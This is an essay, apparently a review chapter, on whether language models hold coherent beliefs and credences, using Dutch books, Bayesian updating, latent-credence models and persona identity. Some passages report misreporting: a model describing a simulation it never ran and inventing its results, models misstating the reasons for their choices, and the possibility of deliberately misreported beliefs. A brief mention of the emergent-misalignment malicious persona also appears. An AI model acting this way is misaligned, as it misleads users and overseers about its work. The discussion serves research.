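The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever happens, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent. For example, suppose a subject has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false) and adding the results. If it rains, the total is 0.4² + 0.5², or 0.41, and if it doesn't, the total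 is 0.6² + 0.5², or 0.61. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would give 0.405 and 0.605, which are both lower.

The argument is weakest where it infers from raters' rewards that the model's states have the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, and raters may also reward what they like to hear. A rater who sees one conversation at a time also can't penalise a model for contradicting what it said in another. If training gives the model's states their function, that function may therefore require less consistency across conversations than within one.

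It is also hard to test whether a model meets the norms, because even a model that raters have trained to be truthful has learned from inconsistent text. When it contradicts itself, it may have failed to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be correctly predicting the kind of text it learned from. Hofweber and colleagues propose pretraining models on text whose consistency researchers control. They report that in their own work of this kind, a model's probabilities seemed to follow how incoherent its training data was.

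### Dutch books

An older argument for coherence uses bets. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. For someone with a credence of 0.6 in the event, 60 cents is a fair price to buy or sell the ticket. If exactly one of two events must happen, and a subject has a credence of 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket on the first and 50 cents for a ticket on the second. It spends $1.10 and gets back $1, because exactly one ticket pays, so it loses 10 cents whichever event happens.

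This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss at prices the subject considers fair. Credences that add up to less than 1 also allow one. A subject with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 will sell both tickets for a total of 90 cents and then have to pay out $1.

Researchers can use the Dutch book argument without placing any bets. A Dutch book is possible exactly when the credences break a rule of probability, so finding one on paper proves that the credences are incoherent. This proof doesn't show whether a model would bet or otherwise act on its credences.

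### Thirty forecasting scenarios

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, its smaller Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. They based their questions on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The prompt told the model it was an expert predictor and asked for a single number between 0 and 1.

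They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each. Normalization requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Monotonicity forbids giving an event a higher probability than another event it implies. Extensionality requires two descriptions of the same event to get the same probability. Gemini broke all three when Filbry and colleagues asked the questions in separate conversations:

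| Rule | Questions | Gemini's answers | Certain loss on $1 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 50% and 55% | 5 cents |
| Monotonicity | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60% and 80% | At least 20 cents |
| Extensionality | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will its death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% | 7 cents |

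In the Donbass case, Gemini would buy the 75% ticket for 80 cents and sell the 70% ticket for 60 cents, leaving it 20 cents down. If the 75% ticket pays, so does the 70% ticket, and the two payments cancel out. If Russia controls between 70% and 75%, only the 70% ticket pays, and Gemini loses another dollar.

When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. They then asked the same questions one after another in a single conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers. Violations fell sharply for all three models. Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios, and Gemma in one of the 30.

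Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability. They suggest that the answers conflict across conversations because no common representation persists from one to the next.

### Weighing the explanation

The sample is large enough to show that the drop is real but too small to measure the rates precisely. One failure in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and six failures in the ten scenarios for one rule would be compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%.

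Some of the violations may also come from the test. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, however small. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 for an event and its opposite count as much as the 0.35 and 0.88 that Gemini gave for whether China would blockade Taiwan. They used a temperature of 0.7, so a model may give slightly different numbers when the same question is repeated. A few pairs of questions also aren't exact opposites or equivalents. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as head of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on 1 January, but he might resign. The test also treats courts blocking a restriction as the same event as courts striking it down, though a court can block a rule temporarily.

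These flaws are unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies. Gemini and Gemma both gave Russia a better chance of controlling 75% of Donbass than of controlling 70%. Both also rated Nvidia's share price as more likely to close below $140 than below $150. Filbry and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, but random variation alone wouldn't often lead two models to make the same mistakes.

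A model's weights are the same in every conversation, so in one sense a common representation does persist. The proposed explanation must therefore be that the weights don't supply a single probability for the event that the model would give however a user worded the question. That is plausible, but the weights could also hold a fairly definite credence that the model reports unreliably. Researchers could compare these possibilities by asking the question many times in each wording. If the replies to both wordings clustered around the same number, the model was reporting a single credence unreliably, whereas different clusters would mean there was no single credence to report.

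The near-perfect results within a conversation are also weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than they seem. Once a model can see that it gave a Democrat 50%, it only has to subtract from 100. Researchers could check whether this is all it does by replacing its earlier answer with 20%. If it then gave everyone else 80%, its second answer would come from the transcript and not from a prior view about the election. Goldstein, who treats each conversation as a separate agent, could say that each agent is mostly coherent, but that is a fairly weak reason to think an agent believes anything about the 2028 election if its credence in a Democratic victory began with a random draw a moment earlier.

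### Changing a credence when evidence arrives

Coherence at one moment doesn't determine how credences should change. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of one hypothesis against another equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Hofweber and colleagues think this rule doesn't yet apply to language models, because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for a model. But they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a chatbot reads users' messages and often search results. So it seems reasonable to ask how the model uses those messages and results.

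*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured whether pretrained models update their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. One example compared the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", with and without the earlier sentence "I prefer reading social observers". It also measured the model's probability for that earlier sentence when it instead came after the writer had named each author. Suppose the odds start at 3 to 1 for Shakespeare, and the sentence is six times as probable from an admirer of Austen. By Bayes' theorem, the odds should become 3 to 6, which is 2 to 1 for Austen.

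The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 comparisons, between the changes in log odds that Bayes' rule requires and the changes the model makes. Larger models generally scored higher. A Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion weights scored 0.658, one with 8 billion scored 0.739, and a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion scored 0.743.

A high correlation doesn't show that the changes are the right size, since a model that always moved half as far as it should could still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues found that all the models moved too little on average. For the 15-billion-weight Qwen model, the typical change was 0.482 of what it should have been on the logarithmic scale. At that rate, the sixfold change in the example would shrink to about 2.4-fold, and the odds would still favour Shakespeare by about 1.3 to 1.

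Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models with up to 15 billion weights, and according to Hofweber and colleagues, such models aren't required to be coherent. For the sentence about a favourite author, the models are also guessing what an imagined writer will say. The results may therefore reflect how well the models predict text more than what they believe.

A coherent subject also can't expect its credence to move in a particular direction. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.6, and you think the forecast is equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. The average is still 0.6. If the two equally likely values were 0.9 and 0.5, the average would be 0.7, so your credence should already be 0.7. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value always equals its present value.

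Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Drift to Coherence* by having Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence. The average probability of each option should have stayed the same throughout. In their example, it drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt included five answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared.

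Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. They suggest that the model gets information about its own uncertainty from its earlier answers, since a varied list shows that several options are still open. As in the forecasting scenarios, the model became more coherent once it had a record of its own answers.

### What reasoning and code add

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two games. In one, the model identifies an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. They compared its probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how well each answer fits each animal. In the other, ProteinWorld, the model uses the results of up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented proteins it has been given. The prompt includes the starting probabilities and the exact distribution of results for each protein,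 which determine the correct updated probabilities.

Without reasoning, the models did badly at both. By the end, the probability they gave the right answer was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player's. A smaller example had four proteins, all equally likely at the start. An experiment then gave a result whose probability density was about 0.354 for one protein, 0.012 for another, and close to zero for the other two. The first protein's probability should therefore be 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B picked the right protein but gave it a probability of only 0.643.

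When Filbry and colleagues turned reasoning on, Gemma wrote out the calculation and got 0.967. It did as well as the ideal player over the full ProteinWorld runs, and its updates in the animal game were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer, which is usually estimated by simulating the experiments many times on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it described running one and made up the results, giving a probability of 85% to a protein that should have had 26%. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and gave that protein 26.6%.

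So reasoning closes most of the gap when the calculation is simple enough to write out, and running code closes nearly all of the rest. The models tested were not the strongest available in 2026, so their failures without tools are weak evidence about what newer models can do.

### What coherent numbers show about belief

Correct answers in ProteinWorld are weak evidence that a model has beliefs, because the proteins don't exist and the prompt supplies every number the model needs. A student can similarly solve a textbook problem about drawing balls from an urn without believing that there is an urn. The animal game is somewhat better evidence, because there the model relies on its own information about animals.

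Coherent probabilities can also be badly wrong, just as consistent answers can. If belief requires an internal state that tracks truth, coherence isn't enough to show belief, because the model may have computed its answer from the text in its context rather than from such a state.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such a state in models that recommend flights. The model has to infer a user's preferences, such as those about price and duration, from the flights the user chooses over five rounds. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant matched that assistant's recommendations 84% of the time. Another version, trained on the users' real choices, matched them 69% of the time, and guessing would give 33%.

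Different beliefs about the user can lead to the same recommendation, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activity. The probes recovered probabilities for the user's preferences that were fairly close to the ideal ones, and closer in the model that had learned from the Bayesian assistant. Altering this activity changed that model's recommendations to some extent. But when the probes recovered better beliefs, the probabilities the model gave to the flights were not reliably closer to the ideal. The model seems to have something like a credence about the user and to use it partially, though its training was designed to produce this.

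An interpretationist doesn't need to find such a state, but would want the stated probabilities to help predict what the model does when it isn't asked for one. Someone who thinks the answers belong to a character would point out that an expert forecaster is also a character, and that the prompt in the forecasting scenarios asked the model to play one.

Incoherent numbers don't show that a model has no credences. People's stated probabilities also break the rules of probability and change with the wording of the question. If a model gave matching probabilities for an obscure event in many separate conversations, with no earlier number to copy and no formula to apply, that would be better evidence that it has credences. The simplest explanation would be that something in the weights kept the answers consistent.

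## Whether one degree of belief predicts a model's choices, and whose it is

When a model puts the chance of rain at 60%, that number may have no connection to what the model would do about the rain. Smolin and Wilder tested for such a connection, following the interpretationist idea that beliefs should help us predict behaviour. If a model has a degree of belief about something, an observer who infers it from some of the model's answers should be able to predict its other answers.

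### Sixteen questions about one unknown

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment with two conditions, and the unknown is whether the first produced the higher average result.

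For each case, the model received 16 prompts. Three require an estimate of how likely the unknown is, as a number, as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen require a yes-or-no decision. One is simply a question, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other twelve form four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The second is a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In the third, failing to screen a sick patient is described as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone who maximises expected value should say yes to all three if their credence is above 20%, and no to all three if it is below. The other sets have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

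### A single hidden number

Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers. It is between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, the chance that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β logit(*z*).

Here *a* = 1 means the model answers yes. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so it is zero at 0.5, positive above and negative below. The researchers estimate α and β separately for each prompt. These two parameters determine the threshold, the value of *z* at which the model answers yes half the time. β also determines how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold.

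Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and β is 2, which makes α about 2.77. The model then answers yes about 75% of the time when *z* is 0.3, and about 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1. If β were 0.3 with the same threshold, the figures would be 54% and 44%, and we could infer little about *z* from the model's choices.

The researchers require β to be positive. Otherwise a single number could encode almost any behaviour, because its digits could in principle list what the model does in every situation. A positive β means that a higher degree of belief in the disease always makes the model more likely to screen. If β were negative for one of the prompts, the model would be most likely to screen under that prompt when its degree of belief was lowest. The equation might still fit its choices, but we could no longer call *z* a belief about the disease.

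Two more assumptions tie *z* to belief. The probability the model states must equal *z* on average, which gives *z* the scale of a probability. Once *z* is fixed, the 16 answers must vary independently, so *z* has to account for any correlation among them.

### How well it predicts

The researchers estimated α, β and the other constants from some of the cases. For the cases they had held back, they calculated *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions.

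Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance. When a model gave different answers to the same prompt in two cases, such as screening one patient and not the other, the predictions should put those cases in the right order. Concordance is the share of such pairs ordered correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. The highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or replacing the equation with more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

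Related questions will usually have something in common, however, and it need not be a belief. *z* might measure only how ill a patient looks, which would push all 16 answers in the same direction without being a probability of anything. A harder test helps here. The researchers gave all the matched prompts the same α and β, and put the threshold that each prompt implies, τ, into the equation:

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)].

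They then estimated α and β from two kinds of prompt, such as bets and costs, and predicted decisions for the third kind. They also trained on two domains and predicted the third. A final test combined the two, so both the domain and the kind of prompt were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell considerably for the weaker models.

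This counts against the idea that *z* is a vague impression of illness, since no particular degree of looking ill corresponds to "at least 20%". At least in the strongest models, *z* seems to work as a probability. But every prompt contains all the information about the patient and has the model reason before it answers, so a model could estimate the risk afresh each time and compare its estimate with the threshold. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can repeat a judgement than that it has a belief stored in its weights.

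Researchers may not need all 16 prompts to find *z*. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined. They measured performance as concordance above chance (0.5), so if the other answers together gave 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. Weak models' stated probabilities predicted their choices much less well.

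### Turning down a good bet

Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely but declines a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. At 60%, the bet gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and it has a positive average gain at any probability above one third. The refusal looks incoherent, and we might conclude that the model never believed the event was 60% likely.

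Smolin and Wilder resist that conclusion by looking at how the model bets across many cases. Suppose it usually accepts the bet when *z* is above 0.7 and usually declines when *z* is below 0.7. Its threshold is too high, as it might be under a framing effect, but its bets still depend on *z*, so we can still learn about *z* from them. If it instead accepts about as often when *z* is 0.2 as when *z* is 0.9, β is near zero, and its bets give us no reason to think it has a degree of belief at all.

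Weaker models often had a higher threshold for a bet than for an equivalent decision described differently. Their choices still varied with *z*, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. The strongest models showed almost none of these framing effects.

A misplaced threshold might not be a mistake, because the model could be averse to risk. Smolin and Wilder take no position on this. The aversion would have to be strong to justify declining the bet above, since a model with a credence of 0.6 should decline only if it weights losing a point more than three times as heavily as gaining one.

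Separating the two failures seems right, but it is of limited help to users. Someone who gets the answer "60%" from a model will expect it to take the bet. She can't tell that 60% is too low for the model to bet unless she has seen its choices in many other cases.

### Relations between beliefs

The test's main limit is that it can't detect conflicts between beliefs about different facts, because it examines only one credence about one yes-or-no fact. One of the Werewolf transcripts shows how a model could pass while holding badly incoherent beliefs. Two of the eight players are werewolves. One villager is already dead, and the model sees the game from the doctor's viewpoint. The werewolves must therefore be among the other six players, and the model's credences that each of the six is a werewolf should add up to 2. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 for each of them, for a total of 3.6. If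 it voted and bet on each player as someone with a credence of 0.6 should, it would pass, because each case involves only one player. A model could likewise give a credence of 0.9 to each of the three answers about Lyon, France and Europe and still bet on each one exactly as that credence requires.

An earlier study, of which Wilder was also an author, gives some evidence that models with one kind of consistency don't necessarily have the other. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and also for the same probability given some further fact about the patient. The first should be a weighted average of the others. If half of such patients exercise, and the risk is 20% for those who do and 40% for those who don't, the overall risk should be 30%. The models typically strayed much further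 from this rule than a simple statistical program trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well when the researchers compared their probabilities with their decisions did not necessarily do well on this test.

### Knowing more than the number says

Yamin and colleagues mainly wanted to compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. They used four medical tasks, two with data from real patients and two with cases from an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. For each case, they asked the model for a probability, then asked it in a separate conversation to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They made no assumptions about how much each kind of error counted in the model's decisions.

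Even so, they could test two things. The first is Wilder's condition that a credence should sum up all the model's information about whatever is uncertain. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 40 of them with it. If the 30% sums up all the model's information, the disease should be equally common among those 40 and the other 60. If 45% of the 40 have it but only 20% of the 60 do, the diagnoses used information from the records that the stated probability left out. The second is whether the model's decisions shift steadily towards diagnosis as its stated probability rises. This test is needed because a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first.

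Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two reasoning settings of GPT-5 on each of the four tasks. All 16 combinations failed the first test, which means the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities lacked. To measure how much, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the model's decision and checked how far the error fell. It fell by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek and each GPT-5 setting, and by 15% for Llama. The fall was largest for heart disease, averaging 16% across the models. On the second test, the results were compatible with a steady shift in every combination except Llama on fever, which clearly broke the rule.

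The strongest models' stated probabilities therefore leave out a little of what guides their decisions. Smolin and Wilder found something similar when they repeated the first test, replacing the single stated number with *z*, which they had inferred from all 16 answers. On their measure, violations were below 5% for highly capable models. Yamin and colleagues warn that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Passing shows only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent with the beliefs it reports.

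### Naming the wrong reason

Models may report the reasons for their choices less accurately than they report their degrees of belief. Freedman and Toni had models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The options might be drugs rated on efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. The model had to pick the drug that would do most for a patient over five years and name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

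Freedman and Toni then worked out from many other choices how much weight the model gave each attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Suppose also that drug A is one level better than the other drug on efficacy, one level worse on safety, and otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes 2 in favour of A and safety contributes 1 against it, leaving a total of 1 in A's favour. The logistic function turns this total into a 73% chance that the model picks A, and efficacy drives the choice.

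These weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices in new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches arose because two attributes mattered almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was furthest ahead, the rate of mismatches fell to 11.0%.

The inferred weights could also be wrong. To test them, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases from three of the settings where the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred from its past choices, and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. In these cases, the model's past choices were usually a better guide to what affected its choice than its own report.

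When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random. The decisions were artificial, and the models were small ones such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, so stronger models may report their reasons more accurately.

Freedman and Toni's finding, which they call "superficial belief", is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. A doctor, for example, can accurately report how worried she is about a patient and still be wrong about which symptom worried her. Asking a strong model is often enough to learn what it believes, but its account of its reasons warrants more caution.

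### Branching conversations

The degree of belief *z*, so far called the model's, could belong to the weights, one instance or a character that the instance is playing. As Wilder explains, this affects how to interpret a disagreement between two characters played by the same model, such as one about whether a patient is ill. If the model is a platform that simulates separate agents, each may be perfectly coherent. If it is a single agent with beliefs of its own, apart from those of its characters, the disagreement may be evidence that its beliefs are incoherent, or that it has none on the matter.

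To study this question, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each domain, five times per case, without asking for a number. They then restarted from each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability. Each case produced 25 probabilities, in five groups that each shared the same written reasoning.

About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case was between groups. If the weights alone determined the belief, it shouldn't matter which group a probability came from. Half of the variation would be between groups if, for example, the group averages had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the probabilities within each group also had a standard deviation of 10 points. One line of reasoning might lead to probabilities of around 60% that Jamie is a werewolf, and another, from the same model reading the same transcript,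 to around 40%.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected answers to all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, though answers that followed the same reasoning as the decisions usually predicted them better, sometimes by a wide margin. They conclude that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's.

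"About half" is also a share of the variation within each case, so the variation itself could be small. If all 25 probabilities were between 39% and 41%, half of the variation could be associated with the reasoning and still hardly matter. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the written reasoning changed a belief or created one. Either way, a second instance given the same text would presumably reach a similar view, so it is natural to count that text as part of whatever has the belief.

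### Weights, machines and threads

Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to a set of weights or a piece of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. The model defined by the weights is an abstract function that doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit one set of beliefs. The hardware doesn't fit either, because servers in New York, Texas and California may each process a different message from the same conversation while serving many other users.

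This leaves the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers calls this a virtual instance. Such a thing isn't mysterious. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is implemented on machines around the world.

A company may also switch models partway through a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers wants the entity we talk with to last the whole conversation, so he identifies it with a "thread", a series of virtual instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before. If the first model in a thread assigned a 60% probability to Jamie being a werewolf and the second assigns 30%, then on this view a single believer has changed its mind.

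Beckmann and Butlin would say that there are two believers. They start with the lists of numbers that a model stores as it processes each token, which later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, choosing the token after the first hundred involves 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information seems to work like a plan. When a Claude model was asked to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it ended the line with "rabbit", and researchers found that its activity already represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line's first word.

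If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not those stored numbers. It would have to process the conversation from the start to compute its own, and it might plan a different ending. When the same model moves to another server, it usually recomputes the numbers too, but the results are almost the same. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think the virtual instance survives a change of server but not a change of model.

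They also use these links to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that nothing in a chatbot persists through a conversation. He thinks the steps have too little in common, because only the transcript and the similar weights connect them. The stored numbers seem to connect the steps more richly than he allows.

The argument against threads is less conclusive because it assumes, as Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge, that mental states depend on internal representations. An interpretationist could reply that if the second model keeps advising the user just as the first would have, the same beliefs predict both models' advice, and replacing the numbers doesn't matter. If the advice changes abruptly, she has her own reason to count two believers.

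### Whether a character can be the believer

Both Chalmers's threads and virtual instances are hard to treat as believers when the model's character changes during a conversation. If a user persuades a helpful assistant to behave like a criminal, no single set of beliefs and desires fits the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think the believer may be a persona, a stable character that we can recognise again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They consider tying the persona either to a single instance or to the model. If it is tied to the model, the helpful assistant in your conversation and in mine could be the same believer.

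Beckmann and Butlin argue that some chatbot characters have an identifiable basis inside the model. This is their reply to people who regard a chatbot's answers as role play and might object that its characters are too fleeting to believe anything. One example is the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment, for instance after training on insecure computer code. Researchers traced it to particular directions in a model's activity, and could produce it by adding activity along these directions and suppress it by subtracting activity.

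Characters also seem to differ in fewer basic ways than one might expect. Another team had Gemma 2 27B play 275 roles and recorded its average internal activity in each. That activity consists of thousands of numbers, but four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In Llama 3.3 70B, it took 19 directions to account for the same share.

If beliefs belong to personas, what a model represents as true should change with its persona. Beckmann and Butlin see evidence of this in Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation can reverse a model's internal truth readings. But the readings for basic science hardly changed in those conversations, and the model trained to play Darwin kept most of its modern view of the world. Many beliefs therefore seem to stay the same when the persona changes, and those beliefs don't seem to belong to a persona.

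Different beliefs may have different owners. The belief that Lyon is in France probably comes from the weights and is shared by nearly every instance and character. A view about whether Jamie is a werewolf depends on a transcript and on the reasoning written so far, so it belongs more naturally to an instance. A claim about being conscious may depend on the character. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no one solution may prove clearly correct.

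Smolin and Wilder's method could help to sort beliefs in this way. Researchers could have a model play a trusting character and a suspicious one in several conversations about the same Werewolf game, and give each character all 16 prompts. If the trusting character's answers predicted the suspicious one's as well as they predicted its own in other conversations, the characters would seem to share a belief that belonged to neither in particular. If they predicted only the trusting character's own answers, researchers would have good reason to treat the character as the believer.

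## Whether a model's internal representations are built from parts

A belief about a game of Werewolf might belong to a model's weights, an instance or a character. In each case, the believer must represent "Jamie suspects Maria" differently from "Maria suspects Jamie". Both sentences contain the same words, so the representations must arrange them differently. Some philosophers think that a thing can have beliefs only if its thoughts have parts it can rearrange like this. Researchers can't tell from a model's prose whether its internal activity has such parts, but they can look for them directly.

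### Why belief might need parts

The best-known argument that thoughts are built from parts comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). They observed that human thought is systematic, in that we don't meet people who can think that John loves Mary but can't think that Mary loves John. They argued that this would be hard to explain unless thoughts had parts, as sentences do. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other.

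Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticizing connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple connected units, the ancestors of today's language models. A network could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated unit for "Mary loves John", and nothing would prevent it from having only one of them. They argued that if a network's states have no parts, its systematicity is an accident, and if they do have parts, the network is just one way of building a symbol system, much as transistors are, and connectionism is not a new theory of thought.

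Gareth Evans had reached a related conclusion in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) by asking what it takes to have a concept. According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for any other property G they have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. So someone who thinks that Lyon is in France, and who has the concepts of Geneva and of being rainy, must be able to think that Geneva is in France and that Lyon is rainy. If they could think nothing else about Lyon, we would doubt that they were thinking about Lyon.

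Evans explained this structure by the thinker's abilities, and he didn't claim that each ability has its own symbol in the head. Interpretationists can therefore accept his constraint and test for it by asking questions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about internal representations. They infer that thoughts have parts because this best explains systematic abilities, and the inference is weaker if something else explains those abilities equally well. A language model might handle both sentences about John and Mary only because its training text contained many sentences of each kind.

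Paul Smolensky defended connectionism against them but agreed that thought has structure. He tried to show how a network could represent that structure, which required solving a problem about combining words.

### The binding problem

A network represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), and we leave out the verb, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both (1, 1). A network with only this sum would have no information about which animals were chasing which.

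This is an example of the binding problem, which is how a system keeps track of what goes with what. Psychologists ask the same question about people. Someone who sees a green square and a blue circle registers both colors and both shapes, and also knows which shape is green.

A network could solve the problem with unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But with 10,000 nouns and 20 positions, it would need 200,000 vectors, instead of 10,020 with one for each noun and one for each position. It also wouldn't be systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because nothing it learned about cats as subjects would apply to cats as objects.

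Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, makes the code for each pair out of a vector for the word (the filler) and a vector for its position (the role). We multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role and arrange the results in a grid, or matrix. We then add the matrices for all the pairs in the sentence. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the two sentences get these codes:

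| | "Cats chase dogs": subject | "Cats chase dogs": object | "Dogs chase cats": subject | "Dogs chase cats": object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matrices differ, so the network can distinguish the two sentences, and it can also recover their parts. Multiplying a matrix by the subject vector (1, 0) gives its subject column, which is (1, 0) ("cats") for "cats chase dogs" and (0, 1) ("dogs") for "dogs chase cats". This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

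The vectors in this example are unusually tidy. In a real network, each number would contribute to the codes for many pairs, so nobody could see the structure by reading the list.

### Replacing a network's encoding with an equation

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper he co-wrote, asked whether ordinary networks come to use them without anyone designing them to. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vectors with the equation

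W(sum of filler ⊗ role) + b.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the multiplication that produced the grid. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result into a vector of the size the network uses. Training adjusts the fillers, the roles, W and b to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then replace the network's encoding of the input with the equation's output and run the rest of the network. If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information about the input that the network needs to produce them.

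McCoy and colleagues began with small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, ten copies of one type of network gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. The networks did badly in a control where every letter had the same role, which left only the information about which letters were present.

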